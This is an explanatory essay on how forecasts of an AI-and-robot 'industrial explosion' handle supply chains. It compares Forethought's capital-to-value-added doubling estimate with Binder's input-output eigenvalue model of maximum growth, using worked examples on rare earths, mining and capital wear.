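# How models of an AI-driven industrial explosion treat supply chains

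## Doubling times, supply chains and complementary inputs

An industrial explosion is a hypothetical period of very fast growth in physical production, which some researchers expect once artificial intelligence and robots can do all the work that people do now. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar, uses the term for a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. The supply of workers limits growth today, because a country cannot manufacture them as it does machines, and a machine with nobody to run it produces very little. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that this is why people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the remainder replacing worn-out equipment.

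Full automation, in which AI and robots can do every task workers now do, would remove this limit. Robots are manufactured goods, so an automated economy could reinvest its output in more robots, machines and power plants, and growth would compound. The speed at which capital can make more capital would then limit output. Binder does not think today's AI systems are close to this point, but asks how fast production could grow if they got there.

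Self-replication would probably take a whole array of factories rather than a single robot. Forethought describes machines making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, with only the collection as a whole reproducing itself. The speed of copying therefore depends on every supplier in the collection, including those several steps removed from building robots.

### Growth rates and doubling times

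The growth rate, g, is the continuous yearly rate at which output or capital grows. An economy that starts with capital K has K·e^(gt) after t years, so its capital doubles in ln 2 / g years, or roughly 0.693 / g. At a growth rate of 0.6 a year, capital doubles in 1.16 years. An industrial system with $100 of capital grows at that rate if it produces new capital at a pace of $60 a year, after paying for materials and replacing whatever wears out.

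A continuous growth rate differs from the year-on-year percentage in most economic news. Growth at a continuous rate of 0.6 a year adds 82% over twelve months, because capital that comes into service in January helps to make more capital in February. Year-on-year growth of 3%, about the recent world average, means a doubling time of 23 years, and growth of 30% means 2.6 years. "60% a year" can therefore mean a doubling time of 1.16 years if the rate is continuous, or 1.47 years if it is year-on-year.

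Under this formula, a given change in g also affects the doubling time more when g is small. Cutting the growth rate from 0.6 to 0.5 lengthens the doubling time by less than three months, while cutting it from 0.2 to 0.1 lengthens it by about three and a half years.

### Capital and intermediate inputs

Capital consists of the durable things that people or robots use in production, such as machines, factories and power plants. In an automated economy the robots are capital too. An intermediate input is a good or service that producers use up in making something else, such as the steel in a car.

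Making an electric car takes both intermediate inputs and capital. The assembly plant buys an electric motor, the motor maker buys permanent magnets, and the magnet maker buys refined rare earths, a group of 17 elements with unusual magnetic properties. The refiner separates these from mined ore in a long series of chemical steps. The motor, magnets and refined metals are intermediate inputs because each ends up inside the next product. Each layer of the supply chain also uses capital that never ends up in the car: the assembly line, the machines that wind the motor's coils, the magnet maker's furnaces and presses, and the refiner's tanks. This capital has its own supply chains, which use some of the same products. A press, for example, needs steel and probably an electric motor.

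A shortage of intermediate inputs reduces output sooner than a shortage of new capital goods. A plant needs its intermediate inputs continuously and roughly in proportion to its output, so a motor maker with half the usual magnets soon makes about half the usual motors. Capital goods last for years, so a magnet maker that receives no new presses can keep producing at its current rate but cannot expand beyond the capacity of the presses it has. An economy that doubles every year needs twice the flow of magnets each year, and it needs twice the stock of presses some time before that.

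Automation changes both the capital and the intermediate inputs that firms buy. In Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts that preceded his essay, a firm that replaces its workers buys robot bodies, which are capital, and rents computing, an intermediate input, from a data centre.

### Variety, replaceability and speed of expansion

Arguments about supply chains often conflate several difficulties. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* doubted that chip production could keep pace with the rest of industry, calling it a "very complex sector with long lead times". Complexity and long lead times are separate problems, and neither matters much unless chips are also hard to do without.

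Supply-chain depth is the number of layers of suppliers, and of distinct specialised products, behind a finished good. It can be considerable even when the chain to any one raw material is short. Banin, D'Agostino and colleagues (2025), in *How vulnerable is the euro area to restrictions on Chinese rare earth exports?*, traced supplier and customer links in a Bloomberg database and found that over 80% of large European firms were at most three intermediaries away from a Chinese rare earth producer. This distance is ordinary, since the average firm is also about three intermediaries from an oil producer. It is also a poor guide to dependence. Volkswagen and the telephone company Telefónica are both one intermediary from a Chinese rare earth producer, but a shortage of magnets can stop a car plant, whereas Banin and colleagues consider service industries less vulnerable because rare earths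 are typically a one-off input for them.

The carmaker and the telephone company differ in complementarity, the degree to which having more of one input fails to make up for having less of another. Car bodies and wheels are an extreme case, because spare bodies cannot make up for a missing wheel. Economists call this fixed proportions, and they measure less extreme cases with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero for fixed proportions and rises as replacement gets easier. Copper and aluminium wiring are much closer to interchangeable. Binder notes that an aluminium conductor carries the same current as a copper one at about 1.6 times the cross-section and half the weight. Substitution can also get easier with time, so a carmaker that cannot redesign its motor in a month may well manage it in five years.

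Suppliers also differ in how fast they can expand, depending on how much capital they need for each unit of output and how long that capital takes to build. Even suppliers of ordinary products can be slow. Electricity is one of the most uniform industrial products and nearly every process needs it, but generating it takes a great deal of capital. When Binder simulated the transition from today's US economy, machinery and metals doubled within months while utilities took years.

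A bottleneck is an input that holds back everything that needs it because it is both hard to replace and slow to expand. Dependence on magnets doesn't slow customers' growth if their magnet maker can double its output every six months, and a slow-growing material does no harm if buyers can easily do without it. A supply chain with more stages has more places where an input might meet both conditions.

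Suppose an economy needs 100 inputs in fixed proportions. Ninety-nine of them double every year and one doubles every four years. Once any stockpile of the slow input runs out, output also doubles every four years, a continuous growth rate of 0.17 per year instead of 0.69. The average growth rate across the 100 inputs still rounds to 0.69, so it does not reveal the slowdown.

### Cost share and necessity

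An input's cost share is the fraction of a product's total cost spent on that input. Its necessity is how much production its buyers would lose without it. Suppose a car costs $30,000 to make and contains a $300 component, a cost share of 1%. Tripling the component's price would raise the car's cost by 2%, and the plant would keep running. But if the component does not arrive and has no substitute, the plant cannot finish the car. The component's low price reflects only how cheaply suppliers can make it while it is plentiful.

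Cost is nonetheless a sensible weight for small disturbances. A firm that can vary its inputs buys more of each until the last unit is worth about its price, so losing a few units costs it little more than what it paid for them. In a large shortfall, the firm also has to give up units worth far more to it than their price, so cost understates the loss.

Rare earths are a real case of this kind. *Global implications of export controls on rare earths*, a paper for the European Central Bank by Aguilar, Darracq Pariès and colleagues, puts the world market at around $5 billion. The industries that rely on rare earths account for 4–7% of US output. China, which has about 90% of the world's refining capacity, restricted exports in April 2025. In May its shipments of rare earth magnets were about 75% lower than a year earlier, according to Banin and colleagues, and some carmakers paused production.

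That episode was too short to noticeably affect national output, so Aguilar and colleagues simulated a severe but partial restriction lasting 18 months. They estimated a loss of 0.3–0.6% of US output. With US GDP at roughly $30 trillion, even 0.3% is about $90 billion, around eighteen times the value of the world market for rare earths. Under a near-total ban with very little substitution possible, the estimated loss rose to around 2%.

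These numbers support only limited conclusions. A loss of 0.3–0.6% is only about a tenth of what the dependent industries produce, and earlier Chinese restrictions on critical minerals, in 2010 and 2023, had limited effects on the wider economy. Aguilar and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of enforcing a severe ban, which would push customers towards substitutes. An embargo also takes effect within weeks, whereas buyers of an input that was growing too slowly would have longer to find an alternative, though not very long in an economy that doubles every year.

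There are two ways a modeller who weights inputs by cost can miss a small but essential input that is slow to expand. One is to add up all capital in dollars, which counts a dollar of magnet presses the same as a dollar of warehouses, so a shortage of presses can't appear. The other is to separate industries but group many products within each. Binder's main calculation divides the US economy into 398 sectors, though he acknowledges that the economy makes millions of products. He treats each sector as indispensable, however small its share of cost, so a shortage of a whole sector's output would show up. But within a sector, every product in effect expands as readily as the sector's average, and a part that makes up 1% of sales barely affects that average. Binder concedes that this could hide a chip bottleneck. Cost data can't show whether it does, because an input with a 1% share has the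 same entry in the table whether it can double in six months or needs six years.

### Three estimates and the questions behind them

In May 2025, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published a note on how quickly robots and other physical capital could first double, given today's physical technology and abundant AI to direct it. Forethought describes the note as rough. The main text's tentative estimate is "on the order of a year", while the appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years".

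In 2026, Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimated how fast an economy using current US production methods could keep growing if it reinvested everything, given what each industry buys from the others. Assuming plants were staffed around the clock, and allowing for resource depletion and construction delays, he found a growth rate of 0.59 a year, or a doubling time of 1.2 years.

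*GATE*, released by the research institute Epoch AI in March 2025, simulates how world output changes as growing computing power automates more and more tasks. Epoch AI reported that, during the period of automation, simulated output grew at 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year, but advised against reading the results as precise predictions.

These estimates measure different things. Binder's 0.59 is a long-run steady growth rate, which applies only after the economy has shifted heavily towards machinery, metals and construction. In the second part of his series, he works out the path from today's US economy, which makes too many consumer goods and services and too few machines for fast growth. On that path, energy production takes roughly four years to double the first time and about half as long to double again.

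Epoch AI's figures are for total world output, including services, while automation is still under way. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) found that under GATE's default settings, growth could pass 20% a year with only 30% of tasks automated. The top of Epoch AI's range, 60% a year, would double world output in about a year and a half. Although this looks close to Binder's result, Epoch AI assumes that AI can replace all human labour without robots or other extra equipment, while Binder's calculation is mostly about supplying that equipment.

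Forethought's figure, like Binder's path from today's economy, describes an initial speed. Forethought calculates it by comparing what capital produces with what it is worth, and does not track the shift between industries. Binder describes his one-year doubling as in line with Forethought's. The two numbers agree, but Forethought's applies at the start of the process and Binder's applies several years later, after an initial period in which he estimates power generation would have needed about four years to double.

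## Dividing output by capital: Forethought's first robot doubling time

Forethought's estimate that robots could double in about a year comes from two short calculations in an appendix. One compares the value of American factories with what they produce in a year, and the other compares the price of a humanoid robot with the value of the work it could do. Davidson and Hadshar list no suppliers in either. Mines, power stations and railways are included only through prices and dollar totals, so the estimate depends heavily on how well dollar values represent them.

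### What factories are worth and what they produce

American manufacturers own about $5.4 trillion of capital and add about $2.6 trillion of value a year. Value added is a firm's sales minus the materials, parts and power it buys from other firms. Dividing capital by value added gives 5.4 / 2.6 = 2.08, so a dollar of capital takes about two years to produce a dollar of value. Forethought uses this as a starting point for estimating how quickly factories could double if they made only more factories and needed no human staff.

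Forethought's published note gives both amounts in billions when they should be in trillions. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, a data vendor's copy of the official capital accounts, puts manufacturing capital at $5.464 trillion for 2022. The error doesn't affect the ratio because both amounts are wrong by the same factor. The note's summary table also inverts its ratios, so its manufacturing figure is 0.48, which is a growth rate per year, not a number of years.

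Two years is the right doubling time only if factories stockpile everything they make and install it all at the end of that period. If each new machine goes to work at once, capital grows continuously at 0.48 a year and doubles in ln 2 / 0.48 = 1.44 years.

Accounting for wear raises the doubling time again. In the data Binder used for *The AI Industrial Explosion*, equipment typically loses 10–20% of its value a year and structures 2–4%. If manufacturing capital as a whole loses 9% a year, the growth rate falls to 0.39 and the doubling time rises to 1.77 years. A loss of about 15% a year brings the doubling time back to 2.08 years. Forethought leaves out both compounding and wear, and the two omissions largely cancel.

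The $5.4 trillion may also be too high for this purpose. The official accounts count software and accumulated research as capital, alongside buildings and machines. If Forethought took its figure from them, as the near match with CEIC suggests, it includes research that nobody would need to repeat to build a second factory. Chemical companies, including drug makers, held $1.5 trillion of the 2022 total, more than the makers of machinery, metals, metal products and motor vehicles combined. If a third of the total were research and software, leaving it out would cut the time factories take to produce their own value from 2.08 years to 1.38.

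Forethought adjusts its two-year estimate for the cost of labour, round-the-clock running, the time it takes to build factories, and better management by AI. Binder's figures help to gauge the labour cost. He estimates that robots costing $30,000, each doing the work of about four people, require around 10 cents of capital for each dollar of yearly wages they replace, and that data centres require another 5 cents. If half of manufacturing's value added goes to wages, replacing all manufacturing workers would add about $0.2 trillion to the $5.4 trillion of capital. At $100,000 a robot, the price Forethought uses in its other calculation, it would add about $0.5 trillion and lengthen the two years by a tenth.

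Running plants around the clock has a larger effect, although it does not triple output, since many plants already run more than one shift. When Binder assumed that every plant in the economy ran day and night, with realistic downtime, the growth rate rose by about 40%. Construction time lowers the growth rate, because a plant produces nothing until it opens and building it faster costs more.

The largest adjustment is for AI directing the work, which Forethought expects to shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. That alone would cut it from 2.08 years to between 0.52 and 1.04 years. Forethought concludes that this method gives a doubling time of "roughly 1 year or less", so the other three adjustments must largely cancel out.

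Forethought derives this factor from differences among today's workers and firms. It cites studies in which the very best workers in mostly manual jobs produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, and others in which top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. Multiplying two by three would give a factor of six, which Forethought lowers because new factories are hard to build that quickly.

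But the figures for individuals measure output per worker, and an economy with free labour needs more output per machine. A worker who spoils fewer parts or keeps the line moving raises both, while one who does the work of two people at two benches saves a wage without raising output per machine. Forethought's factor could be right, but it needs evidence about how much more the same equipment can produce under better direction.

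The calculation also assumes that owners reinvest everything. Replying to a reader, one author noted that doublings would take five times as long if owners kept investing only about 20%, as they do today. Without the gain from AI, they would take even longer, because a fifth of 0.48 is about 0.10 a year, and if capital wears out at 9% a year, nearly all of that goes to replacing it. With a fourfold gain from AI, investing 20% would double capital in about 2.3 years.

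### The price of a robot and the work it does

Forethought supposes that capable humanoid robots appear tomorrow at today's prices, and that AI directs them with the skill of the most productive human workers. A manual labourer in the US earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a robot works three times the hours and gets twice as much done in each, so its work is worth $240,000 a year. Humanoid robots cost roughly $30,000 to $150,000 to produce. A $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months, the cheapest in six weeks and the most expensive in seven and a half months.

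Forethought calls this calculation too simple and lengthens the doubling time for two reasons. First, a $100,000 price covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made the robot, because the manufacturer spreads that cost over many years of production. An economy that doubles its robots every year has to pay for a whole new set of factories within the year. If manufacturers now spread the cost over ten years, doubling in one year multiplies that part of the price by ten, and doubling in two years multiplies it by five.

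The other reason is that building faster costs more. Factories take one to two years to build, and Forethought thinks a five-month doubling would require building them in weeks. Both effects fade at a doubling time of around two years, so Forethought revises its estimate to between one and two years.

How much the new factories matter depends on a number that Forethought does not give, the share of the robot's price that pays for capital. Call it s. With costs in thousands of dollars, the time T in which a robot pays for itself then satisfies

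100 × [(1 − s) + s × 10/T] = 240 × T

The left side is the price after multiplying the capital part by 10/T, and the right side is what the robot earns in T years.

| Share of the price that pays for capital | Years to pay for itself | Years if AI also removes $50,000 of labour cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| 20% | 1.09 | 0.98 |
| 50% | 1.55 | 1.44 |

The supply chain affects the result through s, the share of a robot's price that pays for capital. The robot maker's own assembly plant might account for only a few per cent of the price. But the price of the robot's steel also includes a charge for the steel mill, and the price of the mill's electricity includes a charge for the power station. If robots and the rest of industry are to double every year, the mills and power stations have to double too. Counting more of the supply chain makes s larger and moves the answer further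 down the table. In the limiting case, where the whole price pays for capital, a robot takes just over two years to pay for itself, which happens to be the top of Forethought's range.

Forethought then halves its estimate to "about 1 year or less", because perhaps half the cost of a robot is human thinking that AI could do for free. But the cost of new capital was the main reason the estimate had lengthened, and free AI thinking does not make existing designs of steel mill any cheaper. In the table's last column, removing $50,000 of labour cost saves only about six weeks. However, the table's doubling time is the time a robot takes to pay for itself, and robots would double somewhat sooner with continuous reinvestment, so about a year is still a reasonable reading of Forethought's assumptions.

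A deeper problem with the $240,000 is that it depends on the equipment robots have to work with. An employer pays a labourer $40,000 partly because the labourer uses the employer's tools, vehicles and buildings. If robots multiply without more of this equipment, each new robot has less to work with and adds less output than the one before. Binder puts the yearly value of a robot's work at about $260,000, close to Forethought's figure, and at $30,000 each his robots pay for themselves in about six weeks. Yet when he adds such robots to his model of the whole US economy, running at today's hours, the economy takes 1.2 years to double, compared with 1.1 years if labour cost nothing. Robots are such a small part of the capital an economy needs that cheaper ones would barely shorten the doubling time. Forethought puts less weight on the robot calculation than on the manufacturing ratio.

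The appendix's conclusion of "a few years" is hard to explain, because both methods give a year or less and a later calculation of how quickly robots might eventually double starts from one year. Before giving the longer figure, the appendix also lists reasons to expect the shorter end of the range. People would help the robots, existing factories could switch to making them, and solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled in number about every two years.

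Those products are weak precedents for a whole economy. Solar manufacturers could double their orders for glass and aluminium because they were small customers of much larger industries, which did not have to double as well.

### When one ratio can represent every supplier

The best argument for leaving out suppliers is that prices already include their costs. A robot maker pays for motors, and the price of each motor covers the magnets inside it, the power the motor factory used and a return on that factory's machines. The price of the magnets covers the magnet maker's suppliers in the same way, and so on back to the mine. A model can therefore use a robot's price as the cost of making one more, without tracing the supply chain. This probably works for a hundred thousand more robots too, but prices reflect suppliers' costs at today's scale. They don't include the cost of ore from the next,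 poorer deposit, or the time a supplier would need to double its output.

This argument does not apply to the manufacturing ratio, because value added excludes the inputs manufacturers buy. The $5.4 trillion excludes the capital of mines, power stations, builders and railways, and the $2.6 trillion excludes the value they add. Leaving both out makes little difference if suppliers have about the same ratio of capital to value added as manufacturers.

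A dollar's worth of new machinery is made up of value that many industries added along the way, and the shares sum to one dollar. If industry i adds a share vᵢ and needs kᵢ dollars of capital for each dollar of value it adds in a year, the capital behind one dollar a year of new machinery is

v₁k₁ + v₂k₂ + v₃k₃ + …

This weighted average is the time the whole chain needs to produce its own value. If every industry has a ratio of 2.08, so does the chain. If manufacturers with that ratio add 70% of the value and suppliers with a ratio of 5 add the other 30%, the average rises to 2.95 years. The doubling time with continuous reinvestment then rises from 1.44 to 2.05 years, before accounting for wear. If the suppliers' ratio were 1, the doubling time would instead fall to 1.22 years.

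Real industries differ in both directions. In the data Binder used, construction produced more than four times as much as machinery makers, with only about 1.4 times their capital according to CEIC. Mining is the opposite case, with about $2 trillion of capital in 2022, over a third as much as all of manufacturing. Binder also adds public infrastructure to the capital that industries need, including $4.9 trillion of roads, $1.5 trillion of water and sewage systems and $0.7 trillion of publicly owned power. Together these exceed all the manufacturing capital in Forethought's calculation.

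Even with these additions, Binder's result for all industries is faster than the manufacturing ratio implies. With free labour and plants running their present hours, he finds a growth rate of 0.61 a year after wear, while Forethought's figures give 0.48 before wear. Binder's rate is higher partly because he counts only equipment and structures, leaving out research, and partly because he solves for the mix of industries that grows fastest, which is weighted heavily toward construction. So at today's ratios, leaving out suppliers does not seem to have made Forethought's starting figure too optimistic. Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about this method in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an episode of Forethought's podcast.

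The shortcut fails when a supplier's need for capital changes but the factories' need does not. In a version with robots and round-the-clock staffing, Binder replaced fossil fuels with solar panels and batteries at projected 2030 costs, and the growth rate fell from 0.79 to 0.45. The additional capital would all be at the power company, so a factory would have the same machines as before and might have the same ratio of capital to value added.

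One reader of Forethought's note made a similar point using energy instead of dollars. Citing a review of solar studies, the reader argued that panels take one to four years to generate the energy used to make them, so a solar-powered factory could not copy itself any faster. With continuous reinvestment, the minimum doubling time would be lower, between eight months and 2.8 years. Another reader replied that this applies to current panels, not to solar power in general, since some plant species double in a day or two on sunlight alone. The reply is fair about the distant future, but Forethought's initial estimate assumes current physical technology.

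### The dispute over raw materials

The sharpest objection in the comments on the note was that Forethought had left out raw materials. The commenter argued that robot factories need ore, energy and land, which cheap robots cannot replace. Demand would sharply raise the prices of these inputs, which would then determine the pace of growth, whatever the theoretical doubling time of robots.

One author agreed that a longer study of raw materials would be useful, but replied that the estimate implicitly includes their cost. A dollar of capital can add value by digging up ore as well as by building machines. The calculation in effect assumes that the world's capital is used for mining and building, and gives the time that capital would take to produce output equal to its own value. Prices would rise as deposits ran down, but this has happened before, and people found new sources or managed without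 the material.

This reply describes a calculation for the whole world economy, but Forethought's figures cover only US manufacturing. The reply therefore holds only if mining and power have about the same ratio of output to capital as manufacturing. It is a better defence of the robot calculation, because the $100,000 does include what suppliers paid for their materials.

The commenter then said that finding a deposit and showing that it is worth mining takes over a decade, planning and permits another 1.8 years, and construction and start-up 2.6 years. The author asked how much of this was bureaucracy, and how much faster it could go with robots working day and night and ten times the spending. The author also pointed out that a three-year construction period does not rule out doubling every year, because builders could multiply mining capacity by eight in each three-year cycle. This would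 take a larger share of the robots' work, but a manageable one, because mines cost much less than other industrial capital.

The official figures support this for ore but not for fuel. Mines other than oil and gas held $294 billion of capital in 2022, about 5% of manufacturing's total. Most of the mining sector's $2 trillion of capital is in oil and gas extraction. The arithmetic of eightfold cycles is also right, but builders would have to commit the materials for those mines years earlier, when the economy was much smaller.

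In a separate thread, the author argued that raw materials have not been a serious bottleneck because societies have spent only a minority of GDP on them for at least the past few hundred years. But rare earths also take a tiny share of spending, and some carmakers still paused production when supplies fell. The author conceded that raw materials are complements to other inputs, with an elasticity of substitution below 1, but argued that the economy can spend its output on getting more of them. The disagreement is therefore about how fast mines and wells can expand.

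Another commenter considered how much past growth should reassure us about resource limits. The world economy has grown by four or five factors of ten in the last 10,000 years, perhaps half of that since the Industrial Revolution. Based on that record, the commenter would find it surprising to hit a resource limit within the next factor of ten, but not particularly surprising within the next three. An economy that doubles every year grows tenfold in a little over three years and a thousandfold in ten.

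## Tracing every industry's inputs: the maximum growth rate from input-output tables

Forethought's estimate uses one ratio to represent every supplier. Binder instead used the US government's input-output tables, which show what each industry buys from every other, to calculate how fast all the industries together could reproduce themselves. He published the calculation as the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. On 9 May 2026 he revised it by recalibrating the cost of robots and computing, which lowered the growth rates moderately. He wrote the appendices, which define the matrices and list the data, with heavy AI assistance and describes them as less polished than the main text.

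The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. According to Binder, Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how quickly industry could remobilise for a war with the Soviet Union. The accuracy of the steel projection suggests that industries' buying patterns change little over several years of ordinary growth, but it is weaker evidence about an economy growing at 60% a year.

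### The balance between what industries make and what they use

Everything an industry makes in a year has to go somewhere. Other industries use some of it up, some replaces worn-out capital, some becomes new capital, and households consume the rest. Binder writes this for all industries at once:

x = Ax + Dx + B(dx/dt) + c

Here x is the list of every industry's yearly output in dollars, and c is what households consume. He leaves out foreign trade. The three matrices are tables with a row for each product and a column for each industry that uses it:

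- A contains intermediate inputs. Its entry for steel and cars is the number of dollars of steel that carmakers use up for each dollar of cars they make.
- D contains replacement. Its entry for trucks and mining is the number of dollars a year that mines spend replacing worn-out trucks, for each dollar of ore.
- B contains capital. Its entry for presses and magnets is the value of the presses that a magnet maker has to own for each dollar of magnets it makes in a year.

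The term dx/dt is the yearly increase in output, so B(dx/dt) is the new capital that the increase requires. An industry with $2 of capital per dollar of yearly output needs another $20 of capital to raise its yearly output by $10.

To find the fastest possible growth, Binder sets consumption to zero. If every industry grows at the same rate g, then dx/dt = gx, and the balance becomes

(I − A − D)x = gBx

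where I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. The left side is what remains of each product after industries have used up their inputs and replaced worn-out capital. The right side is the new capital they need in order to grow at rate g. The unknowns are g and the proportions of the different industries in x.

### An economy with two goods

Consider an economy with only two industries, machinery and materials. Machines are the only capital, and for now they never wear out.

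| To make $1 of output a year | Materials used up | Machines owned |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery | $0.40 | $1.00 |
| Materials | $0.10 | $1.50 |

Suppose this economy makes $100 of machines a year. The machinery industry uses $40 of materials. Making that $40 takes another $4 of materials, making the $4 takes another 40 cents, and so on. The chain never ends, but each step is a tenth of the one before, and the total comes to $44.44. The machinery industry owns $100 of machines, and the materials industry owns 1.5 × $44.44 = $66.67, so the whole economy has $166.67 of capital. All the new machines go into expansion, so

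g = 100 / 166.67 = 0.6

and the economy doubles in 1.16 years. If machines lost 10% of their value each year, $16.67 of the $100 would go on replacement, and g would fall to 0.5.

Leaving out the materials industry would give a growth rate of 1. Including only the $40 that machine makers buy directly would give 0.625, and including one more layer of suppliers would give 0.602. Each further layer matters less because a supplier spends only part of its revenue on its own suppliers. If every firm spent half its revenue on inputs, suppliers in the fifth layer would receive about three cents of each dollar of final sales.

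A supplier that needs a lot of capital affects the growth rate much more than one extra layer in the supply chain does. If the materials industry had to own $3 of machines per dollar of output instead of $1.50, the economy would need $233.33 of capital and would grow at 0.43 a year, doubling in 1.6 years. The machinery industry would still have $100 of capital and $60 of value added a year, so Forethought's method, applied to machinery alone, would give 0.6 in both cases. That is correct in the $1.50 case because the two industries then happen to have the same ratio of capital to value added.

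Prices don't affect the growth rate in this calculation. If materials cost twice as much, machine makers would spend $0.80 on them per dollar of machines, and materials makers would own $0.75 of machines per dollar of sales, but the growth rate would still be 0.6. Forethought's ratio for the machinery industry would rise from 1.67 to 5 years, because the industry would add $0.20 of value per dollar of machines instead of $0.60.

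### Why there is one highest rate

No mix of industries lets the two-good economy grow faster than 0.6 a year. Making $100 of machines takes at least $44.44 of materials, and therefore at least $166.67 of capital. An economy that made $100 of each good would need $250 of capital to make the same $100 of machines, so its capital would grow at only 0.4 a year, and $50 of materials would go to waste. A shortage of materials also slows growth: with capacity for $100 of machines but only $30 of materials, machine makers would run at about two-thirds of capacity, and capital would grow at 0.47 a year.

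The same reasoning works for 398 industries with some matrix algebra. Rearranging the balance gives

x = g(I − A − D)⁻¹Bx

The inverse matrix (I − A − D)⁻¹ adds up the whole chain of inputs and replacements, like the $40, $4 and 40 cents in the example. The sum is finite only if the industries together use up less than they produce. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) gives the exact condition, known as the Hawkins–Simon theorem. For intermediate inputs alone, the largest eigenvalue of A must be below 1. Multiplying the inverse by B gives the output required from every industry, at every level of the supply chain, to equip each industry for one more dollar of yearly production.

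Multiplying this combined matrix by the right mix of industries, x, returns the same mix divided by g, so x is an eigenvector of the matrix and 1/g is its eigenvalue. A large matrix has many eigenvectors, but the Perron–Frobenius theorem implies that if all the industries depend on one another, only one eigenvector has no negative entries, and it has the largest eigenvalue. The others would require some industry to produce a negative amount. The maximum growth rate is therefore 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue, as *Dynamic intersectoral models with power-law memory* (2017) explains for models of this kind. In the two-good economy, that eigenvalue is 1.67.

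In a real economy, some industries don't depend on others (machine makers don't need toys, for instance), so a path on which every industry grows at the same rate may not exist. Szyld (1985), in *Conditions for the Existence of a Balance Growth Solution*, proved that it does exist if each industry depends on all the others for either its intermediate inputs or its capital. Otherwise, whether it exists depends on how fast separate groups of industries could grow on their own. This makes little difference to Binder's result. As he notes in the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the fastest-growing economy doesn't invest in consumer goods, because manufacturers don't need them.

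The mathematician John von Neumann posed a more general version of the problem in 1937. As *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) describes it, an economy has a set of processes that each turn some goods into others, and the problem is to find the largest multiple of its inputs that it can produce, for every good at once. Several processes can make the same good, so producers can choose among them. The problem also has a solution for prices and interest, which QuantEcon's *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)*, a programming lecture for economists, computes alongside the growth rate.

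An input-output table lists only one process for each industry, the average of what its firms did that year. The fixed proportions in Binder's calculation therefore come from his data, and von Neumann's mathematics doesn't require them.

The maximum growth rate also applies to an economy that starts with the wrong mix. According to results called turnpike theorems, a planner who wants the economy to grow as much as possible over a long period should move it to the fastest-growing mix and stay close to that mix most of the time. Binder therefore treats g as the long-run growth rate of any economy using these methods.

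### The data

Binder took the intermediate inputs from the 2017 US input-output tables. These were the latest detailed tables, because the Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years and the Bureau of Economic Analysis then takes years to assemble the results. He kept the 398 categories that appear in the tables as both a product and an industry, and divided each industry's spending on each product by that industry's total output.

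The capital data are coarser because the official accounts of fixed assets cover only about 70 broad industries. Each detailed industry is therefore given the capital per dollar of output of the broad industry it belongs to. Binder used a breakdown of capital into roughly 60 types of asset and assigned each type to the industry that makes it, such as mainframe computers to computer manufacturers. Where the breakdown was missing, he used the average for the whole economy. He calculated wear for each type of asset, which matters because the rates differ a lot between industries. Utilities lose about 3% of their capital a year, since most of it is power plants and transmission lines, while electronics makers lose more than 15%.

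Private accounts leave out public infrastructure, so a trucking company would appear to need trucks but no roads. Binder assigned highways to industries in proportion to what they spend on transport, and water systems in proportion to what they spend on utilities. Adding these and publicly owned power raised total capital from about $27 trillion to about $34 trillion.

The growth rate also depends on how many hours plants run. Binder used a Census Bureau survey of factories to define several levels of use. What the survey calls "emergency" use is running around the clock with realistic downtime, while the theoretical maximum is running all 168 hours of the week. Longer hours reduce the capital needed per dollar of output but not the intermediate inputs, since a ton of steel takes the same amount of ore however long the mill runs.

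Binder assumes that a machine loses the same value each year however heavily it is used. If wear instead rose in proportion to output, the growth rate at emergency use would be about 2.5 percentage points lower, a small change. The official figures may also overstate wear for this purpose, because they include the value machines lose when better ones appear, which would not happen in an economy with unchanging technology.

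### Replacing the workers

To replace workers, Binder adds a robot industry and a data-centre industry, which brings the total number of industries to 400. Each job requires computing to run the AI that does it, and physical jobs also require robots. To separate physical from mental work, he uses the share of each industry's employees who are production workers or have no supervisory role.

Binder's estimates of 10 cents of robots and 5 cents of data centres per dollar of yearly wages assume that workers earn $70,000 a year. A server with eight AI chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power supply, and performs about 30 quadrillion calculations a second. Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that one quadrillion a second is plausibly enough to match a human brain. Since the server can run all 8,760 hours of the year and people work about 2,000, one server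 could replace about 130 workers.

Both new industries also have suppliers. Binder assumes that robot makers buy the same kinds of inputs as manufacturers of machinery, electronics, vehicles and electrical equipment, and that robot factories resemble car factories. About half of a data centre's capital is semiconductors. The calculation therefore includes indirect inputs, such as the steel used to build the robots that mine ore for steelmaking.

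### Growth rates and the industries behind them

Starting from 0.61 a year, the rate with free labour and present hours, Binder adds several costs, one at a time.

| Assumptions added at each step | Present hours | Emergency use | 168 hours a week | Doubling time at emergency use (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computing at central costs | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 | 0.9 |
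| Twice the capital for mining, oil and gas | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 1.0 |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 1.2 |
| Some output consumed | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 2.2 |

The third row allows for poorer ore and for replacing fossil fuels. The fourth, which gives the headline result of 0.59, assumes that buildings take an average of six months to become useful and equipment one month. Binder thinks a robot economy would run between emergency use and 168 hours a week. Robots could do maintenance faster than human crews, but equipment would still need to cool and cutting tools would still wear out. With full reinvestment, the doubling time over that range would be between nine months and 1.2 years.

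These are rates of growth in physical output. Binder doesn't convert them to GDP, because an economy where machines make everything, including more machines, would radically change the prices used to calculate GDP.

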